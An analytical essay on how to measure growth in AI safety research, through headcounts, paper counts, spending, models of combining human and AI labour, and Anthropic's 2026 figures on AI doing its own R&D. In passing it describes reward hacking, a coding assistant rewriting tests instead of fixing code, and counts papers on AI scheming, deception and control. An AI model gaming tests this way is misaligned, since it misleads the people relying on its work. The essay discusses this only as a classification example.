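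Silva's definition is deliberately narrow. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Work on the robustness of ordinary AI systems is classed separately, as is most work on social bias. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks research on emerging technologies, uses a much broader definition. It counts research that helps AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use, including work on robustness, explainability and bias. ETO staff labelled sample articles, and the project then trained a classifier to apply the definition to English-language AI research. The classifier found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number grew by 312 percent over that period, or 33 percent a year.

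*Brainrot* (2026) reports a keyword search of leading AI conferences, with results between these extremes. The search found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, or growth of 49 percent a year. That is a little more than a threefold rise, while the count at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose fifteenfold over the same three years. Broad definitions give larger totals and slower growth because they include subjects such as robustness and fairness, which already had large literatures before safety research on language models began growing quickly.

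The broad field has also grown unevenly across countries. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that the number of articles with an American author rose by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, or about 11 percent a year, while the number with a Chinese author rose by 365 percent, or about 36 percent a year.

Which definition of safety research suits the logarithmic model depends on what P stands for. If robustness research from 2018 helps make present systems safe, it belongs in R. In that case the field started with a large stock of research, so its recent growth amounts to fewer doublings. If P is protection against a catastrophe that only much more capable systems could cause, a narrow definition fits better, and even Silva's 2,182 papers may be too many. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up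 72 percent of them. Only 28 papers in six years were on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk.

Paper counts also give equal weight to two months and two years of work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* acknowledges that much safety research appears only in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Some of the growth in paper counts may not reflect more research effort, because safety researchers who used to publish on websites may now submit to conferences, and other researchers may have begun to describe familiar work as safety.

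Still, the papers show that the headcount leaves out many researchers. The project behind the three-conference count searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a connection for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 but for only 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. It may have missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but even so, most safety papers now come from people outside the organisations that a list such as McAleese's would include. If each of Silva's 1,282 papers from 2025 took one researcher-year, they alone would have required twice as many researchers as McAleese's technical headcount.

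The three conferences had accepted 114 safety papers by the end of 2022, counting from 2019, and 1,329 by the end of 2025. That stock doubled 3.5 times in three years, while the count from McAleese's list doubled once. With the same k, the model would give 3.5 times as much progress for the conference papers as for McAleese's list. A forecaster who estimates k from one series therefore cannot use it with the other.

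For AI research as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 102,000 publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, or growth of 9 percent a year. Academics produced 68 percent of the 2024 total and industry only 11 percent, although companies do much of the work on the most capable systems. Companies seem to be publishing less of their best work. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications in 2022 and 6 in 2024, even as its share of notable new models grew. So 9 percent is a poor estimate of how fast capabilities research is growing, and probably much too low.

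The same secrecy makes safety look like a larger part of company research than it is. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on "safety & reliability" with all generative AI papers from a group of leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 20 percent of the companies' papers and 14 percent of the universities'.

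Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, tried to track safety's share of research at individual companies by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the Anthropic sample left out most of its separate alignment blog, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models. One commenter argued that nobody could measure the share from public data, because companies rarely publish research that improves their leading models but often publish commercially useful safety work. That objection seems right, and it applies to any share calculated from company publications.

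### Money

Spending is the least well documented of the three. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, puts global safety spending at roughly $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. Another estimate on the same wiki is about $500 million. Neither is a sound basis for a growth rate, since the difference between them could come entirely from what they count as safety spending. According to the wiki, the figures depend heavily on that definition.

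As a rough check, dividing the larger estimate by McAleese's count of 1,100 technical and non-technical FTEs gives between $640,000 and $1.1 million per person. That is a lot for salaries and overheads at small non-profits and university groups. Either the estimate includes a good deal of spending on computing and on many people who are not on his lists, or it is too high, or both.

There seems to be no reliable public breakdown of AI safety funding by philanthropy, government and companies. Acknowledgements in conference papers suggest which philanthropic funders matter most. Open Philanthropy appears in 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences, and the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest employer on McAleese's technical list. Company spending is the hardest to determine, because a safety team's salaries and computing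 are part of a much larger research budget.

The wiki puts investment in capabilities at more than $100 billion a year, or 100 to 150 times safety spending. This investment includes data centres, which companies will use for years, much of the time to serve customers. Spending on capabilities research would consist of researchers' pay and the computing they use in a given year for experiments and for training new models. The ratio therefore compares the cost of an industry's equipment with the cost of safety research.

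The ratio of capabilities to safety spending may be much smaller inside a company. For computing alone, it is ten to one in Gan's model. It is about sixteen to one using the Anthropic figure that Gan cites, if the rest of the company's research compute went to capabilities. Neither ratio includes pay or measures how much research effort the money produces.

### How classification changes the totals

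Estimates of the amount of safety research depend heavily on how they classify work such as preventing reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. A company has a commercial reason to solve this problem, because customers do not want a coding assistant that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The same fault in a far more capable system could be dangerous. McAleese would count an engineer who does this work on a full-time safety team, but not one who does it on a product team. If the engineer publishes, ETO's definition covers the paper, because it includes research on badly specified goals. Silva's classifier would probably count the paper only if the abstract presents the work as alignment. If the company keeps the work secret, no paper count includes it, and an accountant could reasonably call it product development.

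Part-time safety work creates a similar problem. McAleese counts teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, but acknowledges that many other employees may do some safety work. If 1,000 people at the large companies each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 100 full-time equivalents, more than he lists for the four companies combined.

Keyword searches can miss safety papers and include irrelevant ones. A university researcher who protects image classifiers against misleading inputs may call the work robustness and never use the word "safety", while "alignment" can mean lining up two images. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a search with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, after which a language model removed irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959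 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Counting those 609 as safety papers raises the safety total by 21 percent.

Depending on what is counted and how safety is defined, safety's share of AI research could be 0.1 percent (Todd's two headcounts), 2 percent (ETO), 6 percent (Silva) or 20 percent (company papers on generative AI). A forecast for safety research alone depends on its growth rate, not this share, but the definition also affects the growth rate.

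The table compares growth rates across the series. Where a source has only a first and a last value, the rate assumes constant growth between them. Most of the series cover less than ten years, so the last column extends each rate to a full decade. The result is hard to believe for the narrow paper counts, because ten doublings from Silva's figure for 2025 would mean 1.3 million safety papers a year, about five times the number of all AI publications in 2024. The headcounts are a more plausible guide to long-run growth in human effort, though probably a low one. Spending has no row because no comparable series exists.

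| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doublings per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, fitted curve (McAleese) | 2010–2025 | 21% | 2.8 |
| Technical safety staff, from 300 to 600 (McAleese) | 2022–2025 | 26% | 3.3 |
| Technical safety staff, older fitted curve (McAleese's 2022 count) | 2000–2022 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Safety articles, broad definition (ETO) | 2018–2023 | 33% | 4.1 |
| Safety papers, keyword search (*Brainrot*) | 2022–2025 | 49% | 5.8 |
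| Safety papers, ten conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 107% | 10.5 |
| Safety papers, three conferences (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) | 2019–2025 | 109% | 10.6 |
| All AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | 9% | 1.2 |
| All papers at the ten conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 24% | 3.1 |
| Capabilities research, a reader's guess (McAleese's comments) | about 2025 | 30–40% | 3.8–4.9 |

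## Adding AI labour to human labour

None of these series counts AI labour separately. To include it in R, a forecaster has to convert it into researcher-years and then decide how to combine it with human labour. That decision can change a forecast by several doublings, even when the amounts of human and AI labour stay the same.

### Converting AI work into researcher-years

The human equivalent of a group of AI systems depends on how many copies are running, how fast they work, how good their work is and what share of research tasks they can do. For the tasks they can do, a simple conversion is

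AI labour = copies × speed × quality

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 copies of an AI model around the clock. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so each copy works the equivalent of about 4.4 full-time years. If each copy is three times as fast as a person and half of its work is usable, the 100 copies do about 660 researcher-years of work a year. That is slightly more than the 604 people on McAleese's technical list could do.

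Quality is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it varies so much from task to task. Anthropic tests each new version of its AI model Claude by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. It is unclear how long a person would need to reach 52 times, or whether most people could, so this work has no obvious human equivalent. Anthropic also reports that Claude is still well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue, so a single quality factor covering both tasks would be inaccurate for each.

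A forecaster also has to decide whether to convert AI work into researcher-years by how long people would have taken to do it or by its value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years, so by time it counts as four researcher-years. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have been done without Claude, presumably because nobody thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. It therefore counts for less by value, which is the better measure if R is supposed to predict progress.

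Speed and the number of copies are not fully interchangeable either, although the formula multiplies them. A researcher who works ten times as fast can run an experiment, learn from it and plan the next one ten times as often, while ten researchers at normal speed may all run the same experiment.

If AI systems can do only half of the tasks in a project, doubling the number of copies does not finish the other half any sooner, so the share of tasks that AI can do cannot simply be added to the formula as another factor. How much the remaining tasks delay the project depends on how human and AI labour combine.

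### Sums, products and fixed proportions

Let H be human labour in a year, A the AI labour and E their combined effort, all in researcher-years. If AI work is a perfect substitute for human work, E is H + A. In a Cobb–Douglas function, E is a weighted product of the two. With equal shares it is 2 · √(H · A), where the 2 only sets the scale. If the two kinds of labour are useful only in fixed proportions, say one hour of human supervision for every hour of AI work, E is twice the smaller of H and A.

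Suppose human labour stays at 600 while AI labour rises from 600 to 60,000. Combined effort starts at 1,200 under all three formulas. Under the sum it rises to 60,600, or 5.7 doublings. Under the equal-share product it rises to 12,000, or 3.3 doublings. Under fixed proportions it stays at 1,200, because the 600 people were already supervising as much AI work as they could.

One formula contains all three cases. Economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form:

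E = 2 · (½ · H^θ + ½ · A^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. The formula is the sum at θ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas product as θ approaches 0, and fixed proportions as θ falls towards minus infinity. At θ = −1 it is twice the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller value. The economist Benjamin Jones illustrates the difference in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) with two equally weighted inputs that both start at 1. If one grows without limit, so does their geometric mean, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

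| Combination | θ | Combined effort after the rise | Gain in doublings | Most it could gain from AI labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 60,600 | 5.7 | no limit |
| Cobb–Douglas, equal shares | 0 | 12,000 | 3.3 | no limit |
| Moderate bottleneck | −0.5 | 3,967 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2,376 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Fixed proportions | −∞ | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

These gains are in effort per year, but progress in the logarithmic model depends on the total effort accumulated. Suppose the field starts with 3,500 researcher-years, about the total from McAleese's list, and AI labour stays at 60,000 for one year. The accumulated total then grows by 4.2 doublings under the sum, 2.1 under the product, 0.7 under the harmonic mean and 0.4 under fixed proportions, where the field still adds 1,200 researcher-years.

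The product can give a higher forecast than the sum when AI labour starts from a low level. If AI labour grows a hundredfold, from 6 to 600 researcher-years, the sum gains only one doubling, because AI contributed so little at the start, while the product gains 3.3. The product grows more because it assumes that 600 people with very little AI help accomplish only 120 researcher-years of work, and that people with no AI help accomplish nothing. The last assumption is plainly false, since people did research before AI existed, so the Cobb–Douglas form can only be a reasonable approximation once AI labour is substantial. The sum becomes implausible when AI labour is very large, since it implies that 60,000 researcher-years of AI labour would accomplish almost as much with no people involved.

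The equal shares are another assumption. A hundredfold rise in AI labour is 6.6 doublings, and the Cobb–Douglas gain is that number multiplied by AI's share. The gain would be 1.3 doublings at a share of 20 percent and 5.3 at 80 percent.

### The additive and multiplicative views

People who plan alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) often assume one of these formulas without writing it down. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online post from 2025, starts with the common claim that AI systems will do most of the important safety work during a short period of very rapid AI progress, so most work done now matters little. The post traces this claim to an additive view, in which alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. Part of the case for pausing AI development also seems to rest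 on this view, if the purpose of a pause is to allow time for research that will go faster later.

In the multiplicative view, human experts become managers of AI researchers, and progress is limited by how well people can direct the AI systems and judge their results. Better human understanding makes all the AI labour more useful. The post concludes that whatever people learn today will be worth ten times as much in research output later, and that it is especially important to start on ambitious ideas now.

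With logarithmic returns, the multiplicative view implies only that human work keeps its value as AI labour grows, not that it becomes more valuable. Suppose 60 people join the 600. Under the equal-share product, combined effort rises by 4.9 percent, whether there are 600 or 60,000 researcher-years of AI labour. The extra effort is ten times as large in the second case, at about 590 researcher-years instead of 59, but an equal step of progress also requires ten times as much effort, so the gain is 0.07 doublings in both cases. Under the additive view, the gain falls from 0.07 to 0.0014 doublings, so human work loses nearly all of its value. For human work to become more valuable as AI labour grows, the bottleneck has to be stronger than in the Cobb–Douglas form. With the harmonic mean, for example, the gain from the same 60 people rises from 0.07 to 0.14 doublings.

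One commenter on the post doubted that human supervision would be the bottleneck for long. He expected progress to be limited more by whether a laboratory could use its most capable models without risking a catastrophe. He argued that researchers should work now on scalable oversight, or ways to check AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge, because it would help with every research problem at once. The post's writer replied that nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe scientifically, and that doing so would take fundamental research. The commenter thought it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried by two plans. They disagreed about which human input is scarce, but both assumed that something other than the amount of AI labour would limit progress.

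Another commenter suggested that AI systems multiply a person's competence, which can be negative. He found them useful only when he almost knew the answer, because then he could spot the convincing wrong answers they usually gave first. The formulas above don't allow for this, because in all of them more AI labour either helps or does nothing. If people act on results they cannot recognise as wrong, combined effort could fall.

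### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones models the combination of human and AI labour task by task. People can do every research task, and machines can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more output per dollar than a person would, and the laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how good they are at those tasks, and θ. Jones takes θ to be negative, which means that slow tasks limit overall progress.

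In official statistics, labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending, so in Jones's main example machines account for the other third. He sets θ at −1 and finds that if machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. With θ at −1, one can think of the tasks as being done one after another. The machine tasks took up a third of the time behind each unit of progress, so removing that third makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend its machine budget on people, which gives it 1.5 times as much human labour and speeds up the remaining tasks by the same factor, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A field that could not hire anyone, such as the one that stays at 600 people, would progress only 1.5 times as fast.

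The limit is lower still if AI can do only some of the machine tasks. Much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes. If AI performs half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress is only 1.44 times as fast.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With θ still at −1, infinitely capable machines could speed up research at most fourfold by taking over 25 percent of the human tasks, and at most 225-fold by taking over 90 percent. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. The machine productivity needed for that speedup falls from about 100 times the current level when 60 percent of the tasks are automated to about 10 times when 80 percent are.

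These multiples describe the initial speed-up in research. In the logarithmic model they apply to the flow of effort, so a 2.25-fold acceleration is 1.2 doublings of the flow. Treating it as a multiple of progress over a decade would leave out the model's diminishing returns. Jones also separates the initial effect from the long-run one.

The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. Those estimates came from differences among the people on a team, so it is uncertain whether they apply to an AI system and its supervisor. To support the estimate, Jones notes that a computer needs a minute for a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not made progress at anything like that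 rate. This is good evidence of bottlenecks when machines do a narrow set of tasks, but less so for systems that keep learning new ones. Jones also allows that progress could accelerate enormously in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking.

David Demitri Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect* (2026) tries to identify the alignment research tasks that will remain for humans. It sorts the research into four kinds: carrying out specified technical work, doing open-ended technical work within a domain, turning a vague concern into a precise question, and judging which directions matter. AI automates a task sooner if people can specify it well and check the result easily. In March 2026, Africa expected near-complete automation of specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. For formulating precise questions, he expected speed to roughly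 double and no large change within 18 months.

If a team spends half its time carrying out specified work and half formulating questions, these forecasts imply that it could work at most four times as fast, or two doublings, no matter how many AI copies it runs. Africa's evidence on formulating questions, the slower half, comes mostly from conversations with researchers, and he calls the quantitative evidence thin.

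Anthropic has some evidence that AI judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 percent. Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the test cannot show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. It does show that models improved at a kind of task that Africa expected AI to master late, though choosing the next step in an investigation is easier than choosing what to investigate.

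### What the 2026 measurements show

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on the share of the company's AI research done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic compiled the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it.

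Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure effort. If the 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work. But people spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads, and they presumably save time on many of the others, so the true figure could be well below or well above 1.35. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected more fundamentally to measuring AI's share of the work, because having AI changes what work a company chooses to do.

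Counting copies is even less informative. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, about 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research went to safety. If safety had the same share of the agents, about 3,600 were working on it, six times the number of people on McAleese's technical list. But without knowing how fast the agents work and how good their work is, nobody can tell whether they did more than those people.

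Other figures from Anthropic measure output per person. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026, it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its newest model with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the truth was somewhat lower. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

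The October figure appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

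METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main evidence, which is that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

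This is better evidence than the polls because it concerns results, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

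The reported speed-up of 12 times and the measured one of 2 times can both be right, because faster labour speeds up progress less than proportionally when other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, do not grow with it. Anthropic had claimed that doubling its overall progress would require an uplift about ten times as large as it was then observing, or around 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of only about 5 times, if uplift means staff getting through the same sequence of work that much faster. METR's result fits this guess better than Anthropic's claim, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration and that staff overestimated their own speed-up.

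### Why activity overstates effort

Writing code is only part of research. If an engineer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the week's work gets done only about 1.4 times as fast. The engineer spends the rest of the week deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and reading other people's code. Some of these tasks may take more time than before. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

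AI also adds low-value work. Suppose an engineer used to make five important changes a week, each worth ten units. With AI, the engineer makes the same five changes and 100 small ones worth a tenth of a unit each. That is 21 times as many changes, but their total value is only 20 percent higher. Anthropic's poll in March avoided part of this problem by asking about the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway. It still relied on their guesses about how they would have performed without AI, and few of them had worked without it recently.

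Putting the eightfold rise in code into the logarithmic formula would add three doublings to the flow of effort. The fourfold answer from the March poll, taken at face value, would add two. If staff were really 1.4 times as fast, that would add about half a doubling. The sensible course is to count completed research of a fixed standard, if anyone can define one, and otherwise to treat lines of code and numbers of agents as upper bounds.

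### Loss and repetition among many agents

The same caution applies to forecasts that multiply today's AI labour by the number of copies companies will be able to run. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that as a laboratory puts more agents and computing power into one problem, a growing share of the agents' work is wasted or duplicates other agents' work. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and a limited number of people must direct them all. In his example, a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects the final limits to be the best researchers' intuition and the time experiments take.

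Lambert also thinks that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can improve a single measure of a model's performance, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together without making something else worse. Computing power for research is also expensive, and people will keep deciding who gets it. He therefore expects AI progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential in retrospect, although he predicted at least a year of rapid progress first. METR's finding that the pace had doubled is compatible with this forecast. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, which counts somewhat against his view, but it was not confident in this assessment.

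Better coordination could reduce the repetition. Agents can already share their findings with one another, as they did in an Anthropic experiment on an AI safety problem, and some now assign work to others. A person may then need to set only a few broad goals instead of 300 separate tasks.

How much AI agents add to research depends on how many different ideas they produce. Suppose there are 100 ideas worth trying and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will try nine or ten different ideas, 100 agents will try about 63, and 300 will try about 95. If the agents coordinate, 100 of them can cover all 100 ideas. With 300 agents, coordination adds only about five ideas and leaves 200 agents with nothing new to try. To get more from them, the laboratory would need models that produce different ideas from one another, or new ideas drawn from the results of early attempts.

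## Whether effort or spending is the right unit

Because converting agents into researcher-years is so difficult, a forecaster might count money instead and assume that each doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress. This would give the same forecast as counting effort if prices never changed, but in AI research prices change quickly, and some rise while others fall.

### Two cases in which they differ

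The argument for counting effort is that progress comes from the work people and machines do, whatever it costs. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on people and half on AI labour, and a dollar buys the same amount of work from either. AI labour then becomes ten times cheaper, while the budget and its split stay the same. If human and AI work add up, yearly effort rises from 1 (0.5 + 0.5) to 5.5 (0.5 + 5), or by about 2.5 doublings. A forecaster who counts only spending would miss this gain.

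Now suppose the laboratory doubles everyone's salary to stop them leaving for a competitor. Spending on people doubles, but the same people do the same work. Similarly, when a company hires a safety researcher from a non-profit at twice the salary, the field's spending rises but its number of researchers doesn't.

These errors can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose spending in a field has doubled every two years, and half of those doublings came from rising pay. A forecaster who estimates k per doubling of spending will get half the value of k per doubling of effort. The forecasts will still be right while pay keeps rising at its old rate, because using half the k with twice as many doublings gives the same total. They will be wrong once prices stop following that trend, as they have now that AI does part of the work.

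### The case for spending

Spending is easier to check than effort, because accountants audit a company's books but nobody audits estimates of how many researchers an AI agent is worth. Anthropic has had to disclose its finances because it plans to sell shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses. There is no comparable record of how much work that money bought.

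Total research spending also includes computing power for experiments, which a count of human and AI labour leaves out. If two laboratories had the same staff and the same AI agents, but one had ten times as many chips for testing ideas, that laboratory would probably progress faster.

A forecaster who counts spending also does not have to guess how well one input can replace another, and the evidence on that is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace computing power in research. In their baseline model, it can, fairly easily. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which increases the computing power a useful experiment needs each year, they found the opposite.

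Spending may be a better measure of human work than headcount. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues point out that spending gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less. If a field has 100 researchers on $200,000 a year and adds 100 weaker ones on $100,000, headcount doubles but spending rises by only half. When pay matches ability, the rise in spending is the better estimate of the rise in effort, measured in researcher-years of fixed quality. Pay is a weaker guide to ability in AI safety, where an able researcher may choose a non-profit over a company that pays several times as much.

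The accounts are less useful for separating research from other spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. That sum covers final training runs, experiments and agents doing research, as well as any use of Claude by staff who do no research. Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Auditing the total therefore shows little about how much research effort the company made, and even less about how much of that effort went to safety.

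### Dividing spending by a price index

The obvious compromise is to start from spending and remove the effect of prices. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write this as

growth in effort = growth in spending − growth in input prices

where the growth rates are logarithmic, so that they can also be read as doublings. Effort here is broader than human plus AI labour, because it includes computing power for experiments. If salaries double in a laboratory that only employs people, both terms on the right are one doubling and effort does not change. If spending doubles twice while prices double once, effort has doubled once.

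The best-known use of the method is by Bloom and three fellow economists, who asked whether a constant amount of research can sustain constant percentage growth. They divided research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and called the result the effective number of researchers. As the OECD essay explains, this is the number of scientists the budget could employ if it paid for nothing else. They then divided the technology's growth rate by this number to get research productivity.

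For semiconductors, Bloom, Jones and colleagues took the growth rate from Moore's law, a doubling about every two years, or 35 percent a year. They added up research spending at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers around the world, and found that the effective number of researchers had risen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since progress had not sped up, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year. Their published article (2020) gives the same result.

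"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and that it fell in more than 85 percent of the individual companies studied. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Slower growth accounted for less than a factor of two of that decline, and the rise in effort accounted for the rest.

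Dividing spending by wages removes a large distortion. If pay had risen by 5 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, it would have grown eightfold, and a forecaster using unadjusted spending on semiconductors would have counted 7.2 doublings instead of 4.2.

But the adjustment works only if spending is divided by the pay of a researcher of fixed quality. In the field that grew from 100 to 200 researchers, average pay fell to $150,000. Dividing spending by that average gives 200 again, which is the headcount with no adjustment for talent. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own series. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduates' average income would rise too slowly and the effective number of researchers too fast. When they divided by economic output per person instead, the results were similar.

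Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, regard dividing spending by wages as only a partial correction. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu arguing that it may not account for the difference between the average researcher and the next one a field could hire. Large spenders also push up the prices they pay. If every AI company tried to double its safety team in the same year, much of the extra money would go to higher salaries for people already in the field, and those raises would barely show up in a national wage series for graduates.

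Which spending was included mattered more than which wage was used. When Bloom and his co-authors weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold (3.0 doublings) instead of 18-fold. With a broader definition it rose 26-fold (4.7 doublings), and for Intel alone it rose 347-fold (8.4 doublings), because Intel was tiny in 1971. Measuring safety spending only at the newest companies would overstate its growth in the same way.

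### Why wages are not enough when AI does the work

Dividing spending by a wage gives the right answer when salaries double, but not when AI labour becomes ten times cheaper. The effective number of researchers then stays the same, because neither spending nor the wage has changed. Bloom and his co-authors would count the gain as a rise in research productivity. They wanted to know what a constant number of people could achieve, including with the better equipment those people can afford as the economy grows richer. Their method suits that question, but not a forecast that counts AI labour as part of effort.

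Such a forecast needs an index that covers people, AI labour and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show how to weight these inputs. A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will divide its budget so that an extra dollar adds the same amount of effort whichever input it buys. If 60 percent of the budget then goes on experiments, 1 percent more experimental computing power raises effort by about 0.6 percent. So each input's share of spending can serve as its weight, even if the exact formula for combining the inputs is unknown.

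This works well for small changes in price, but less well for a tenfold fall, because the shares may change along the way. The table shows several indices for the laboratory that splits a fixed budget equally between people and AI labour. Because spending is constant, effort rises by the same factor as the index falls.

| Price index | Level after AI labour becomes ten times cheaper | Rise in effort | Doublings |
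|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | 1.00 | none | 0 |
| Cost of the original mix of human and AI work | 0.55 | 1.8-fold | 0.9 |
| Equal spending shares throughout | 0.32 | 3.2-fold | 1.7 |
| Cost of the new mix of human and AI work | 0.18 | 5.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Cost of whichever labour is cheaper | 0.10 | 10-fold | 3.3 |

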